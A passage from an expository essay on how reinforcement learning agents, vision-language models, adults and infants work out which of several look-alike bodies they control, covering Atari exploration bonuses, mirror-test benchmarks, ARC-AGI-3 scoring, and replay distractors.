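To explore, the agent combined the location with an estimate of which room it was in and the reward it had collected so far, and counted how often it reached each combination. Reaching a combination it had counted N times earned a bonus of 1/√N, so unfamiliar combinations were worth more. After 100 million steps of *Montezuma's Revenge*, a standard agent scored 13 points without the bonus and 6,635 with it. Another standard agent, trained for 500 million steps, scored 29 without the bonus and 11,618 with it. Because the bonus also depended on the room and the collected reward, these gains can't be attributed to the location alone.

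A control agent that received the true location scored 6,600 in *Montezuma's Revenge*, so errors of one or two cells seem not to have mattered there. In *Venture*, the control agent scored 1,100, while the agent with the estimated location scored only 204.

Neither Atari system would reliably solve the four-square grid. The network of Choi and colleagues computes a cell's attention weight from the current frame, so four identical squares in similar surroundings would get similar weights. The predictor of Bellemare and colleagues takes the current and previous frames as input, but not the agent's last action. Both systems use contingency during training to learn what controllable things look like in a particular game. Afterwards they find the avatar largely by its appearance, and the grid is designed so that appearance doesn't help. Nico compares its motor signals with motion every time it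 encounters a new object.

### A self-model that predicts errors

The term "self-model" has also been used for something that doesn't locate a body. In *Learning to Play With Intrinsically-Motivated, Self-Aware Agents*, Haber, Mrowca and colleagues (2018) placed an agent in a simulated room with one or two objects. The agent can turn, move, and push any object it sees within two metres. Its only goal is to learn about the room.

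One network, the "world-model", learns either to predict the results of the agent's actions or to infer the actions from their results. A second network, which Haber and colleagues call the self-model, predicts how large the world-model's errors will be. It takes the last two camera images and a possible next action, and outputs a probability distribution over the size of the error at each of the next several steps. The agent then favours actions that it expects to produce large errors, because it has the most to learn from them.

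At first the agent mostly learned how its own movements change the view. Once it could predict these changes well, it turned to the objects. An agent that solved the inverse problem and followed its self-model had an object within reach in about 61% of frames, compared with 0.4% for an agent that acted at random. It also became better at identifying the force it had applied to an object, with 51% accuracy instead of 42%. Its accuracy on its own forward and backward movement stayed at about 95% when no object was within reach.

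The world-model contains a predictor of the agent's effects, and this self-model predicts that predictor's mistakes, so it holds information about what the agent doesn't know. It doesn't represent which body is the agent's, and nothing else in the system serves as a marker. The camera moves with the agent, and no other body in the room could be mistaken for it.

Looking for errors may not help an agent find its avatar either. Haber and colleagues describe an agent that presses an object into the ground. The object doesn't move however hard the agent presses, so no inverse model could recover the force. An agent attracted to errors may therefore keep pressing. In the four-square grid, such an agent could be drawn to a corner, where two of its actions have the same result and reveal less about which square it controls.

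### What the designers built in

Nico is programmed to compare its own movements with what it sees in the mirror, a method Scassellati called "this dumb simple algorithm", according to Yale Alumni Magazine's *I, robot*. The other systems that locate a body also rely on a method their designers chose. Kemp and Edsinger ranked patches by how much they depend on the arm. Bellemare and colleagues labelled the pixels that depend on the agent's actions, and Choi and colleagues trained a network on a problem that requires attention to things the agent controls. These systems had to learn a good deal for themselves, but none had to discover that comparing actions with movements was worth doing.

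Their success shows that the comparison works with real cameras, cluttered rooms and many different games, but not that an agent trained only to earn reward would learn to make the comparison. Such an agent is rewarded for finding its body only when doing so raises its score.

The standard agents in the Atari experiments show that reward alone can teach an agent to steer a character. The first of Choi and colleagues' standard agents, which had no component for finding the avatar, scored 19,620 points in *Qbert*, compared with 23,962 for the version with the exploration bonus. But a character in an Atari game usually looks the same in every episode, so the agent could learn how a figure of that shape and colour responds to its actions without working out which figure it controls. An experiment can test whether reward alone makes an agent search for contingency only if the candidates look alike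 and the one the agent controls changes from one episode to the next.

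## People and reinforcement learning agents in games with several possible avatars

De Freitas, Uğuralp and colleagues modelled their self-identification tests, or "self-finding" tasks, on simple video games. In *Self-orienting in human and machine learning*, they compared 124 human players with well-known deep reinforcement learning algorithms, in which the policy is a neural network with many layers. The people performed close to optimally, while the algorithms were far from optimal, even though they do very well at learning much more complex video games.

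Palmer and Mueller's University of Basel course, *Towards a Computational Model of Reality*, cites the study and illustrates the idea with a grid game. As in the four-square grid, two key presses rule out every body but one. Palmer and Mueller present this as a basic form of self-perception.

A player can be close to optimal without identifying her avatar immediately, because even a perfect reasoner needs some moves to work out which avatar it controls.

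### One level, played as well as possible

Suppose the green goal cell is in the middle of a large open grid. Square A starts three cells to the left of the goal, B three cells below, C three cells to the right and D three cells above. The player controls one of the four, and each of the others moves in a random direction at every step. A player who knew which square was hers would need three steps to reach the goal.

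A player who doesn't know which square is hers can start with any direction, since each brings one square closer to the goal and takes the other three further away. Say she presses "right", and A and B go right while C and D go elsewhere. She can then rule out C and D. A is now two cells to the left of the goal, while B is three rows below it and one column to the right. The two are equally likely to be hers, and no move helps both, because A needs to go right and B needs to go left or up.

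Her best move is narrowly "right" again. Two more presses would take A into the goal, which would show her which square is hers even if B kept matching by chance. If A is hers, she finishes in three steps. If B is hers and A now goes a different way, she has found her square but is five steps from the goal, so she finishes in seven.

The first press might instead have ruled out every avatar except B and C. Both would then need to go left, so pressing "left" would test them and also make progress, whichever was hers.

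A player who doesn't know which square is hers needs about five steps on average, even with perfect play, which is two more than if she knew. Comparing players with the three-step route would therefore make even a perfect player look inefficient. The right standard for self-finding is the best that anyone could do without being told which square is theirs.

### When the avatar only partly obeys

People can mistake another avatar for their own when they only partly control theirs. Kumar and Srinivasan (2014), in *Naturalizing Sense of Agency with a Hierarchical Event-Control Approach*, showed 16 volunteers eight yellow circles, called "wolves", and a smaller blue "sheep". The wolves were identical except for their numbers. Each volunteer steered one wolf with a joystick and tried to catch the sheep before another wolf did. Three of the other wolves also chased the sheep, and four moved at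 random.

The volunteer's wolf moved in a direction that combined the joystick with a chasing program:

wolf's direction = w × joystick direction + (1 − w) × program's direction

The weight w varied between trials and was 0, ¼, ½, ¾ or 1. At w = ¼, a volunteer who pointed the joystick 90 degrees away from the program's choice turned the wolf by only 22.5 degrees. The computer's chasers followed the same kind of program, so a weakly controlled wolf moved much as they did. In trials where volunteers had some control, they caught the sheep 22% of the time, and the strength of their control made no significant difference. If all four chasers had been equally successful, each would have caught the sheep 25% of the time, so human steering seems to have given no advantage over the program.

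After each trial, volunteers named the wolf they thought they had controlled. They also rated, from 0 to 8, how strongly they identified with it and how much their actions had affected it. When volunteers named the right wolf, their identification scores rose with their level of control if they had not caught the sheep, but did not differ significantly between levels if they had. Kumar and Srinivasan take this as evidence of a hierarchy, in which control over a movement matters to the sense of self mainly when a person has not achieved their goal. The scores combine the number of responses with the ratings, so they do not separate accuracy from confidence.

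A second experiment, with 22 volunteers, examined which wolves people mistook for their own. The four wolves were the volunteer's own, a computer-controlled chaser and two that moved randomly. When the computer-controlled chaser caught the sheep, its misidentification score was higher than that of the randomly moving wolves. When the volunteer's own wolf caught the sheep, the two scores did not differ significantly.

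Kumar and Srinivasan conclude that people tend to misidentify with whichever agent seems to offer more control, including control over the goal. But a perfect reasoner would make some of the same mistakes. The random movers were not trying to catch the sheep, and volunteers in the first experiment were told this in the instructions. If those in the second experiment also knew it, they could infer that the wolf that caught the sheep was either the one they controlled or the computer's chaser. Anyone who could not tell from the movements which wolf was theirs would then have good reason to choose that one.

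The mistakes are therefore compatible with near-optimal play in the games of De Freitas and colleagues, because a weak joystick gives even an optimal player little evidence about which avatar they control.

### Why one picture is not enough

The algorithms' poor results are harder to interpret, since an agent can fail at self-finding because it lacks memory. A self-finding game is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a decision problem in which the agent observes only part of the state. In the four-square grid, the full state consists of the squares' positions and which square is the avatar, but the picture shows only the positions.

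An agent in a POMDP can keep a belief, b, which gives a probability to every possible state. In Zhou (2023), in *Reverse-engineering the Self*, a set of slides on a theory of the self, the update after an action a and an observation z has the standard form:

b′(s′) ∝ O(z | s′, a) × Σₛ T(s′ | s, a) b(s)

T is the probability that action a turns state s into state s′, and O is the probability of observing z in the new state. ∝ means that the agent rescales the results to add up to 1. If the avatar stays the same throughout an episode, this reduces to the Bayesian calculation for matching actions to movements. If the agent could be switched to another square during an episode, T would include the probability of a switch, and the agent could never be completely sure which square it controlled.

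A network that receives only the current picture has nowhere to keep this belief. Suppose A is one cell to the left of the goal, B is one cell to the right, and each is the avatar in half the episodes that lead to this picture. The agent should press "right" if it controls A and "left" if it controls B. But the picture is the same in both cases, so the network must press "right" with the same probability, p, in both. If it never presses "up" or "down", its chance of reaching the goal on that step is

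½ × p + ½ × (1 − p) = ½

whatever the value of p. More training can't change this.

A network without memory could in principle learn to get partly around the problem by repeatedly pressing "right". This would drive its own square to the right-hand wall, while squares that move at random would wander. After a while, the square at the wall would probably be the agent's, and the network could identify it from the current picture, using the grid as its memory. This would take many steps, and the clue would fade as soon as the square left the wall.

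Programs that play Atari games often receive the last four frames together. These show three movements, which are enough to pick the right square 98% of the time when the other squares move at random, but the agent also needs to know which keys it pressed. A network that receives only the frames has to infer its actions from them. When those actions were random, as many are early in training, it can only guess. A suitable agent therefore needs either its recent actions alongside the frames or a recurrent network that takes its last action as an input and carries information forward from step to step.

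Training is also difficult because knowing which square it controls does not help the agent until it can steer that square to the goal, and it is slow to learn steering while it does not know which square it controls. If A is to the left of the goal, "right" is the correct move only in the quarter of episodes in which A is the avatar. The agent may instead learn a crude rule, such as moving in the direction that most of the squares need to go, which earns some reward and needs no memory. To do better, it has to learn to remember, identify and steer at the same time, and a small improvement in one of these skills may not increase its reward without the others.

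### What people already know about games

Another objection to the comparison is that people come to a new game with a lifetime of experience, while the algorithms usually start with none. Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, measured how much some of this experience helps. They first gave 40 people a simple platform game without instructions. The players did not know which figure they controlled, but they finished in just under a minute, with about 3,000 key presses. Another 40 people played the same game with new textures that hid what the objects were, and needed about two minutes and 6,500 key presses.

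A reinforcement learning agent designed for games with rare rewards needed about 4 million actions for either version. That is about 1,300 times as many as people needed when they could recognise the objects, and about 600 times as many as they needed when they could not. Recognising objects such as a ladder or a princess explains only a small part of the gap.

Dubey and colleagues then built a larger game, with a key to fetch and a door to reach, and changed one kind of cue at a time. A different group of 120 people played each version.

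| Version of the game | Average time (minutes) | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Ladders that need an unusual sequence of keys | 3.6 | 6 |
| Plain coloured blocks in place of recognisable objects | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Textures in empty space that resemble platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| Misleading objects, such as coins in place of enemies | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| Textures in empty space, and a different look for every platform and ladder | 7.6 | 14.8 |
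| Plain blocks hidden among many decoy blocks | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| None of the visual cues about objects | 20 | 40 |

General expectations mattered more than knowledge of particular things. Players lost more time when they couldn't tell objects from background than when they could see the objects but not recognise them. They also relied heavily on the expectation that things that look alike behave alike. In the last version, their movements were almost random, and many gave up.

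Even there, pressing the left key moved the player's figure to the left, so a player could find her figure by pressing keys and watching. She spent most of the twenty minutes learning where she could stand and what would kill her. The study does not measure how long people took to find their figures, so we can't tell from it which of these expectations help people do so.

The expectation that similar things behave alike is one of people's most useful assumptions about games, but it could even mislead them in the four-square grid. All four squares look the same and the player controls only one, so someone who learned how one square behaves and applied this to the rest would be wrong. People have to give up the assumption to solve such a grid.

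They keep the more abstract expectations that one of the bodies is theirs, that it will respond consistently to the keys, and that it is worth pressing a few keys to find out which one it is. People also have these expectations before the experiment starts. De Freitas and colleagues suggest that self-orienting, their name for this ability, lets people adapt flexibly to new settings. This suggestion does not depend on whether people are born with the ability or learn it over years of having a body. An earlier version of the paper goes further and calls self-orienting "a crucial target for engineers wishing to develop flexible agents".

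The comparison is less informative about what the algorithms could learn, because people have already practised finding themselves in mirrors, on video calls and in other games. A fairer comparison would train an agent on a wide range of games in which its body keeps changing, then test it in a new one. If an agent with enough memory still failed, its lack of human experience would be a much weaker explanation.

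### Slow learners and built-in theories

Deep reinforcement learning algorithms also learn slowly in games where nobody has trouble finding the avatar. *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning* (Tsividis, Loula and colleagues, 2021) compared people with several programs on 90 simple video games, with 20 people playing each game. One of the programs was Double DQN, a well-known variant of the first deep reinforcement learning system for Atari games. All the objects were plain blocks of colour, with a different colour for each kind of object, so players could learn which colour was theirs and keep following it.

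Tsividis and colleagues measured efficiency as the fraction of a game's levels that a player completed, multiplied by the number of levels completed per step. On this measure, Double DQN was more than 100 times less efficient than people in 67 of the 90 games and more than 10,000 times less efficient in 22. One example is *Bait*, in which the player pushes boxes into holes to clear a path to a key. Double DQN won the first level as quickly as people did, but took 250,000 steps to solve the first two and never solved the other three.

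Agents may also score poorly in self-finding games because their algorithms need a great deal of experience to learn any game. Researchers could separate the two explanations by training the same agent on two versions of a game, one where the avatar has its own colour and one where it looks like the other bodies. The difference in final performance would show how much of the difficulty comes from finding the avatar.

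Within the DQN family, the newer program Rainbow, which combines several improvements to DQN, did no better than Double DQN on average in the 90 games. Tsividis and colleagues think this is partly because people usually finish within 1,000 actions, when both programs are still exploring at random. Other newer programs may differ in ways that matter more for self-finding, such as memory or broader training. SZU-AdvTech-2024's *304-self-orienting-in-human-and-machine-learning* adapts the code from the self-finding study to train Double DQN in a grid world with adjustable levels. Its documentation explains how to train the agent and plot its performance but gives no scores, so it is not yet a replication.

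EMPA, a program that Tsividis and colleagues designed with more built-in knowledge, did much better in the 90 games. It starts with assumptions about objects, physics, agents and goals, and it assumes that the game can be written in a simple description language. Even with only ten kinds of object, this language allows more than 3.6 × 10³⁷ games. EMPA uses Bayesian inference to work out which description fits its observations, then runs the most probable one as a simulator to plan its moves. In 79 of the 90 games, its efficiency was between a tenth of people's and ten times theirs.

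EMPA is given a lot of information that helps it find its avatar. In the description language, one kind of object is always the avatar, so every game that EMPA can represent includes a body for the player. EMPA also receives a list of objects and their positions instead of raw pixels, and its designers assume that it can observe the game's complete state, including what the avatar is carrying. Any remaining uncertainty would be about the avatar's colour, which EMPA would need to identify only once per game.

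The four-square grid would violate one of EMPA's central assumptions, that objects of the same kind have the same causal powers. EMPA would treat the four red squares as one kind, although only one responds to the keys. Tsividis and colleagues mention that an extension could divide a kind into sub-types, which might help.

The way EMPA explores is also poorly suited to the task. It brings together kinds of object that it has not yet seen touch, such as its avatar and an unfamiliar block, to find out what happens. In the four-square grid, the useful experiments are key presses, and no objects need to touch. EMPA is good evidence that built-in assumptions can make a program learn games as quickly as people do, but it doesn't show that the program could tell which of several identical bodies it controls. Its method of scoring explanations would suit that problem if someone added the avatar's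 identity to the things it has to explain.

### Self-location as "centering"

Paul, Ullman and colleagues (2023), all four of whom also worked on the self-finding study, place such games within a larger theory of the self. To solve an unexpected problem, they argue, a person has to work out what kind of environment she might be in, locate herself in it, and understand the problem in relation to that location. They call this "centering", which means getting one's bearings in an environment while also representing oneself as an agent in it. To "re-center" is to move to a different location or a different way of framing the problem. They define having a self as the ability to center and re-center, and think that building this ability into machines could be an important step towards an artificial agent that can think for itself.

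Zhou, whose slides present this theory, illustrates it with someone who wakes in a dark, unfamiliar room. She first has to find the light switch by touch. Once the light is on, she sees a clock and realises that she is late to speak at a meeting. She now has a different problem in a larger space, and the route to the switch no longer matters. A simpler case is the dot that marks the reader's location on a map. Someone who has never used a map has to learn that this mark, seen from above, stands for her own body.

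Zhou summarises the definition in four parts. An agent has to build a "core self", place it in a model of the environment, match it with representations of its body from both the inside and the outside, and be able to shift its centre to new places and new problems. The matching matters most in the four-square grid, because the agent has to connect the source of its key presses with one of four squares seen from above. A short program that applied Bayes' rule to the squares could do this perfectly without being able to notice that it was facing a different kind of problem, so finding the avatar is only part of having a self under Paul and colleagues' definition.

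Paul and colleagues also want a version of the theory that engineers could build. The ordinary POMDP treats which square the agent controls as one more unknown, like the position of a hidden key. Their enriched version, the ePOMDP, represents the state of the agent separately from the state of the world, so locating itself is a different problem from locating objects. A further layer, the meta-ePOMDP, switches to another ePOMDP when the current one no longer fits. *Reverse-engineering the centered self* describes agents of this kind for two sets of "centering games" and reports that the models reproduce features of human problem-solving that alternative models miss, especially the difficulty of searching among different ways to represent a problem.

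An agent using an ordinary POMDP can still find its avatar, as the update rule for the four-square grid shows. A designer who knew every possible problem in advance could combine them into one enormous POMDP and do without the extra layer. The case for the extra layer therefore depends on how well it predicts what people find difficult, and on whether it makes the search manageable when there are many possible problems.

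## Vision-language agents among look-alike bodies

Vision-language agents start with a great deal of second-hand experience of games and bodies, unlike the algorithms in the self-finding games of De Freitas and colleagues, which started with none. A vision-language model is a neural network that takes pictures and text as input and writes text in reply, and its developers train it on huge collections of both. To turn the model into an agent, a program called a harness sends it a picture of the scene and a list of possible actions, carries out the action it chooses, and sends the next picture. The network doesn't change during the test, so the agent can keep what it learns about its body only through what the harness sends next, such as earlier pictures, past actions or the model's own notes.

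### What the model already knows

The training data of a vision-language model almost certainly includes descriptions of mirrors, video games and Gallup's chimpanzees. The model may have learned from them that moving and watching is a good way to find out which body it controls. If it passes a self-identification test, that isn't evidence that reward alone can teach an agent to look for contingency between its actions and a body's movements. The test can still show whether the agent applies the method, because the training data can't reveal which body an experimenter picked at random for one episode.

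A model with knowledge of mirrors may not recognise one. In *MirrorBench*, Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026) placed a marked simulated body in front of a mirror. The model had to reach the mark by moving the body's hand in one of six directions at each step. The scenes were the same at all four levels of the test, but the prompt gave less information at each level. At the first level, it mentioned the mirror and supplied a template for reasoning about it. The second level removed the template, the third also removed any mention of the mirror, and the fourth no longer stated that the mark was on the agent's own body.

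People succeeded every time. The best of the 18 models succeeded in 50% of trials at the first level, 27% at the second, none at the third and 3% at the fourth. An agent that moved at random succeeded in 1.5% of trials overall. Many models did worse than this agent on other measures because they kept moving the hand towards the reflected body and away from the real one.

Guo and colleagues conclude that the models lack an understanding of themselves. But a person who didn't realise she was looking at a mirror would also reach for the mark in front of her, so the two harder levels may mainly test whether a model notices the mirror. Average scores were lower with robot bodies than with human ones at every level, which Guo and colleagues attribute to training data that mostly shows people. At the first level, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached the mark in 61% of trials with robot bodies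 and 46% with human ones, but its average over the benchmark's four measures was still lower with robot bodies.

### Five versions of a mirror test

MirrorBench has only one body, so the agent never has to choose between candidates. *MIRROR on the Wall* (Ziliotto, Beneduce and colleagues, 2026) adds other bodies in one version of its test. The agent controls a humanoid robot in a simulated room and sees through its eyes, but can't see its own body directly. It can step forward or back, turn 30 degrees left or right, or declare that it has finished. It has 100 steps to learn its body colour from a mirror and go to whichever of three cubes matches. The mirror has no frame or label, but the agent is prompted to identify its colour "using mirror evidence", so it knows to look for a mirror.

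The first condition is this basic task. The second removes the mirror but keeps the prompt. In the third, the prompt opens with a false statement of the agent's own colour. The fourth adds one to six other robots moving around the room. In the fifth, the agent explores a cluttered room where objects and other robots partly hide the mirror, and it names a colour instead of choosing a cube. Ziliotto and colleagues ran eight models in each condition, with 21 episodes per model.

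| Model | Mirror | No mirror | False colour in prompt | Other robots | Cluttered room |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.90 | 0.52 | 0.14 | 0.67 | 0.48 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 0.71 | 0.14 | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.14 |
| Gemma4 26B | 0.57 | 0.10 | 0.29 | 0.19 | 0.05 |
| Gemma4 31B | 0.57 | 0.05 | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.10 |
| GPT 5.1 | 0.52 | 0.19 | 0.52 | 0.38 | 0.24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.43 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.71 | 0.19 |
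| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.43 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.19 |
| Ministral 3 14B | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.24 | 0.33 | 0.00 |

Without a mirror, six of the models scored well below the one-third success rate expected from guessing among three cubes. Their low scores partly reflect appropriate caution, because they were instructed to keep exploring if uncertain, and an episode that ran out of steps counted as a failure. Qwen 3.6 Plus, for example, chose a cube in only nine of its 21 episodes without a mirror and got three right, as expected from guessing.

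Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the right cube in 11 of 21 episodes without a mirror. Ziliotto and colleagues attribute such successes to shortcuts or guessing. A model that guessed in every episode would do at least this well about 6% of the time, so with eight models tested, luck could plausibly explain one such result. Claude also named a body colour in each of these episodes without any evidence for it.

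The false statement cut Claude's successes from 19 to three, even though Claude saw the mirror in every episode. An agent that only presses keys cannot be misled this way, because nobody can tell it in words which body it has. Developers usually train models to rely on their opening instructions, so the drop may be due more to reliance on the prompt than to an inability to read the reflection.

Another reason scores in the cluttered room are hard to interpret is that the agent was never instructed to find out its own colour. Its instructions were to explore and to observe the other robots, though each reply had to include an "identification". Most models ended most episodes without committing to a colour.

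### Finding the right reflection among several

The fourth condition most resembles the four-square grid. The other robots appear both directly and in the mirror, and their colours may be similar or identical to the agent's. Ziliotto and colleagues intended the agent to work out which reflection its actions move. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the right cube in 15 of 21 episodes, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen 3.6 Plus in 14 each, and Gemma4 26B in 4. Gemini led by only one episode, and the 95% confidence interval for its score runs from roughly 0.5 to 0.9.

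Some of the low scores come from episodes in which the model never chose a cube. Ministral 3 14B chose one in only eight episodes and was right in seven. Gemma4 26B chose one in 15 and was right in four, about what guessing would give, although it nearly always saw the mirror before choosing.

A right answer in this condition doesn't show that the agent found its own body. The score depends on the colour of the cube, so an agent with a blue body still succeeds if it mistakes another blue robot for itself. Even when no other robot shares its colour, the agent can use the cubes to narrow its options. Its colour always matches one of the three cubes, so it can rule out any robot whose colour doesn't.

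Suppose the number of other robots is equally likely to be anything from one to six, and each gets one of the benchmark's ten colours at random. An agent that saw every robot and guessed among the robot colours that matched a cube would be right about 73% of the time. It would match the best model's score without comparing its actions with any robot's movements. The exact figure depends on how the experimenters drew the colours, but the shortcut exists unless the other robots usually share the colours of the two wrong cubes.

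A second shortcut uses geometry. When the agent squarely faces a flat mirror, its own reflection is straight ahead and faces straight back. Another robot's reflection would do this only by coincidence, so the agent may be able to pick out its own body from a single picture.

The set-up also makes real contingency matching difficult. At each step the model receives only the current picture, its position and orientation, and short written notes from earlier steps, so it can't compare two pictures directly. To find out which reflection turned when it turned, it would have to note the robots' positions in words and compare that note with the next picture, allowing for the change in its own view. A model could do this, but none of the published measures shows whether any did. They record how long the mirror was in view and which colours the model named, not whether it moved in order to see which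 reflection moved with it.

Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded in 15 of 21 episodes with other robots present and nine of 21 without them, which would be unexpected if extra candidates only made the task harder. One likely reason is that it looked for longer. It averaged 43 steps with other robots present, with the mirror in view for 23 of them, compared with 24 and seven in the basic task. Chance could also explain the difference. Two sets of 21 episodes with the same underlying success rate would differ by at least six successes nearly one time in ten, and with eight models, such a gap is more likely to appear in at least one.

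Together, the eight models succeeded in 53% of episodes with the mirror alone, 46% with other robots and 18% with no mirror. The mirror clearly helped, and at least some models read a colour from it and acted on that colour. There is much weaker evidence that they used their own movements to choose among reflections. Claude succeeded 14 times among other robots, only slightly more often than with no mirror.

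### ARC-AGI-3: games without instructions

The strongest models since then have taken ARC-AGI-3, a test that bears on the question indirectly. It is a collection of original puzzle games, described in the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Each game appears on a 64 by 64 grid of cells in up to 16 colours. The player's controls are some or all of five keys, an undo key and clicking on a cell. There are no instructions, and AI models are told only that they are playing a game and should try to win.

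The player therefore has to find out what the keys do, which in many games presumably includes finding out what they move. *VISTA* (2026), which presents an agent for these games, says the player has to infer the roles of objects, the rules, hidden states and possible goals. One possible role is being the object the player controls. But a game played only by clicking may have no avatar.

When one of these games has an avatar, timing does little to help the player identify it, because nothing changes until the player acts. As in the four-square grid, the player has to try different keys and see what moves differently.

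The ARC Prize Foundation set out to test four abilities: exploration, modelling, goal-setting, and planning and execution. Self-identification is not one of them, and the foundation's design rules don't call for several bodies that look alike. If the avatar has its own shape or colour, a player can find it once and recognise it by sight in later levels.

The rules limit how much a model's prior knowledge can help. The designers avoided resemblance to existing games, as well as letters, numbers and familiar symbols such as keys. They also kept the games' informal names private, because a name might hint at the goal. When the foundation tested Gemini 3 Deep Think on an earlier ARC benchmark, the model's reasoning used the benchmark's colour code, which the prompt hadn't mentioned. The foundation took this as a strong sign that the model had seen a lot of ARC data in training. Any well-known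 self-identification test could have the same problem, although a model that recognised the test would still have to find its body if the experimenter assigned it a new one each time.

### What a total score leaves out

When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. On 3 September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that the new model scored 62.7% with the Standard harness, which lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. Astra scored 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between turns and condenses long conversations so that the model can reuse earlier work. Both scores are for the 55 unpublished games that ARC Prize uses to test commercial models.

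A score near 100% is good evidence that Astra can find out what it controls in the games where this matters. Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels, which would be hard without this ability. But the score can't show how Astra recognised its avatar, or whether it could do so among identical bodies.

Low scores are even less informative, because a player who knows exactly what it controls can still misunderstand the goal or plan badly. Scores also depend on memory, which helps an agent keep track of which object moved but also helps with rules, goals and plans. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, improved once it could retain its reasoning and condense its history. It solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had solved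 any level beyond the first. Perception may be another source of difficulty. *DiG-bench* (2026) rewrote five of the public games as text to gauge how much of the challenge is visual and spatial, though some of the puzzles were too spatial to copy exactly.

The scoring formula gives little weight to the moment when a player finds its avatar. For each completed level, the score is

(human actions ÷ agent's actions)²

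with a cap slightly above 1. The human figure comes from people playing the game for the first time, so it includes their own exploration. The levels then count in proportion to their number, so the second counts twice as much as the first. The 25 public games have 183 levels, according to *Schema* (2026), or about seven per game. In a seven-level game, the first level is worth 1/28 of the total.

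Suppose people finish the first level in ten actions, and an agent needs five extra actions to find its avatar. Its score for the level falls from 1 to 0.44, but its score for the whole game falls by only two percentage points. The first level is also deliberately easy. In one public game, random key presses win it once in 355 tries.

An agent can make some progress without identifying which object it controls. StochasticGoose, the program that won a 2025 preview competition, scored 12.58% on three hidden games. It learned to predict which actions would change the picture and used those predictions to guide its search. This is a form of contingency, like the player-dependent screen regions in the Atari experiments, but the program only had to predict whether something would change, not identify its body.

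No test published by October 2026 seems to have placed one of the newest models among several identical bodies and scored whether it found its own. The four-square grid would be an easy test to run. After each key press, the harness could send Astra every picture and key press so far and ask which square it controls. ARC Prize observed that Astra turns unfamiliar games into compact logical rules and tracks their state in its own shorthand. With notes like these, Astra would probably need only two or three presses to identify its square if the others moved at random.

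## Replays of the agent's own behaviour and copies of its policy

Replays of the agent's earlier behaviour and copies of its policy are harder to rule out than squares that move at random, because they head for goals and turn as the agent would. If the squares also look identical, the agent can identify its own only by checking which one's movements match its present actions.

### How often a replay matches

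Suppose the agent presses each key a with probability p(a), and a replay follows a recording of the same agent in an unrelated episode. At any step, the agent presses a with probability p(a), and the recording also contains a with probability p(a). The two are independent, so the probability that both are a is p(a)². Adding this up over all the keys gives the replay's match rate:

m = Σ p(a)²

The replay, like other distractors, is still a candidate after t steps with probability mᵗ. The table shows three agents, each with four keys that always work.

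| How often the agent presses each key | Match rate of a replay | Steps until the replay survives less than 5% of the time | Average steps until the first mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25%, 25%, 25%, 25% | 0.25 | 3 | 1.3 |
| 70%, 10%, 10%, 10% | 0.52 | 5 | 2.1 |
| 95%, and the rest shared equally | 0.90 | 30 | 10.3 |

The agent in the bottom row would need all thirty steps of the four-square grid to rule out a single replay this reliably, so it would have no steps left in which to use the answer.

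With n keys, the match rate also equals

1/n + Σ (p(a) − 1/n)²

The sum is zero only if the agent presses every key equally often. A replay of the agent's own behaviour therefore matches at least 1/n of the time, and more often if the agent presses some keys more than others.

A predictable agent must therefore vary its actions on purpose. A few steps are enough, because a single press chosen at random from the four keys, with equal probability, has a three-in-four chance of exposing the replay, whatever the recording contains. Pressing a key that the agent rarely uses works even better. If the agent nearly always pressed "right" in the past, a match on "right" multiplies the odds that a square is its own by only 1.05, while a match on "up" multiplies them by 60. One match on "up" therefore provides as much evidence as about 80 matches on "right".

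The variation also has to be unpredictable. If an agent has learned to open every episode with "left, up" and see which square moves that way, it can reliably rule out random movers. But a replay that starts at the beginning of an old episode opens with the same moves, so it passes the check every time. An agent that always tests itself with the same rare key has the same problem once the experimenter starts recording those tests. Choosing each test press at random avoids this, because the old choices don't predict the new ones.

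The formula also assumes that the recorded episode has nothing in common with the present one. Suppose the goal is equally likely to lie in any of the four directions, and the agent goes towards it 90% of the time. Over many episodes the agent uses all four keys equally often, and a replay matches 25% of the time on average. But the replay matches 81% of the time when the goal lay in the same direction in both episodes, and 6% of the time otherwise. It matches on all of the first three steps in 13% of episodes, compared with fewer than 2% if the agent had pressed keys at random. Reporting only the average match rate therefore makes such a test look easier than it is.

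### Babies watching their own legs

Bahrick and Watson showed five-month-old babies live video and a replay of their own legs because two earlier experiments had not ruled out other explanations. Both earlier experiments used a recording of another baby and a four-minute test. In the first, 20 babies spent 65% of their looking time on the other baby, but they could see their own legs directly and might simply have compared them with the live video. Bahrick and Watson then hid the legs of another 20 babies under a bib and tray. These babies spent 66% of their looking time on the other baby, but they might still have recognised their own clothes or the shape of their legs.

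Bahrick and Watson removed those clues by using a replay. They filmed each of 20 babies for four minutes and, after a break of about five minutes, showed the baby the recording beside the live picture. Both screens showed the same legs in the same clothes and yellow booties, and the bib again hid the real legs. The babies spent 69% of their looking time on the recording, and 18 of the 20 looked at it more than at the live picture. To tell the screens apart, they had to match what they saw with what they could feel their legs doing.

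One other possible explanation is that the babies kicked more, or less, during the recording than during the test, and preferred the livelier picture. Bahrick and Watson noticed no systematic difference, but they didn't measure it. Their experiments with other babies handled this better, because each baby's live picture became the next baby's recording, so the two screens showed about the same amount of kicking across the group. The babies in the replay experiment may also have been bored with the live picture, since they had just watched their own legs live for four minutes, but to avoid it for that reason they still had to know which picture was live.

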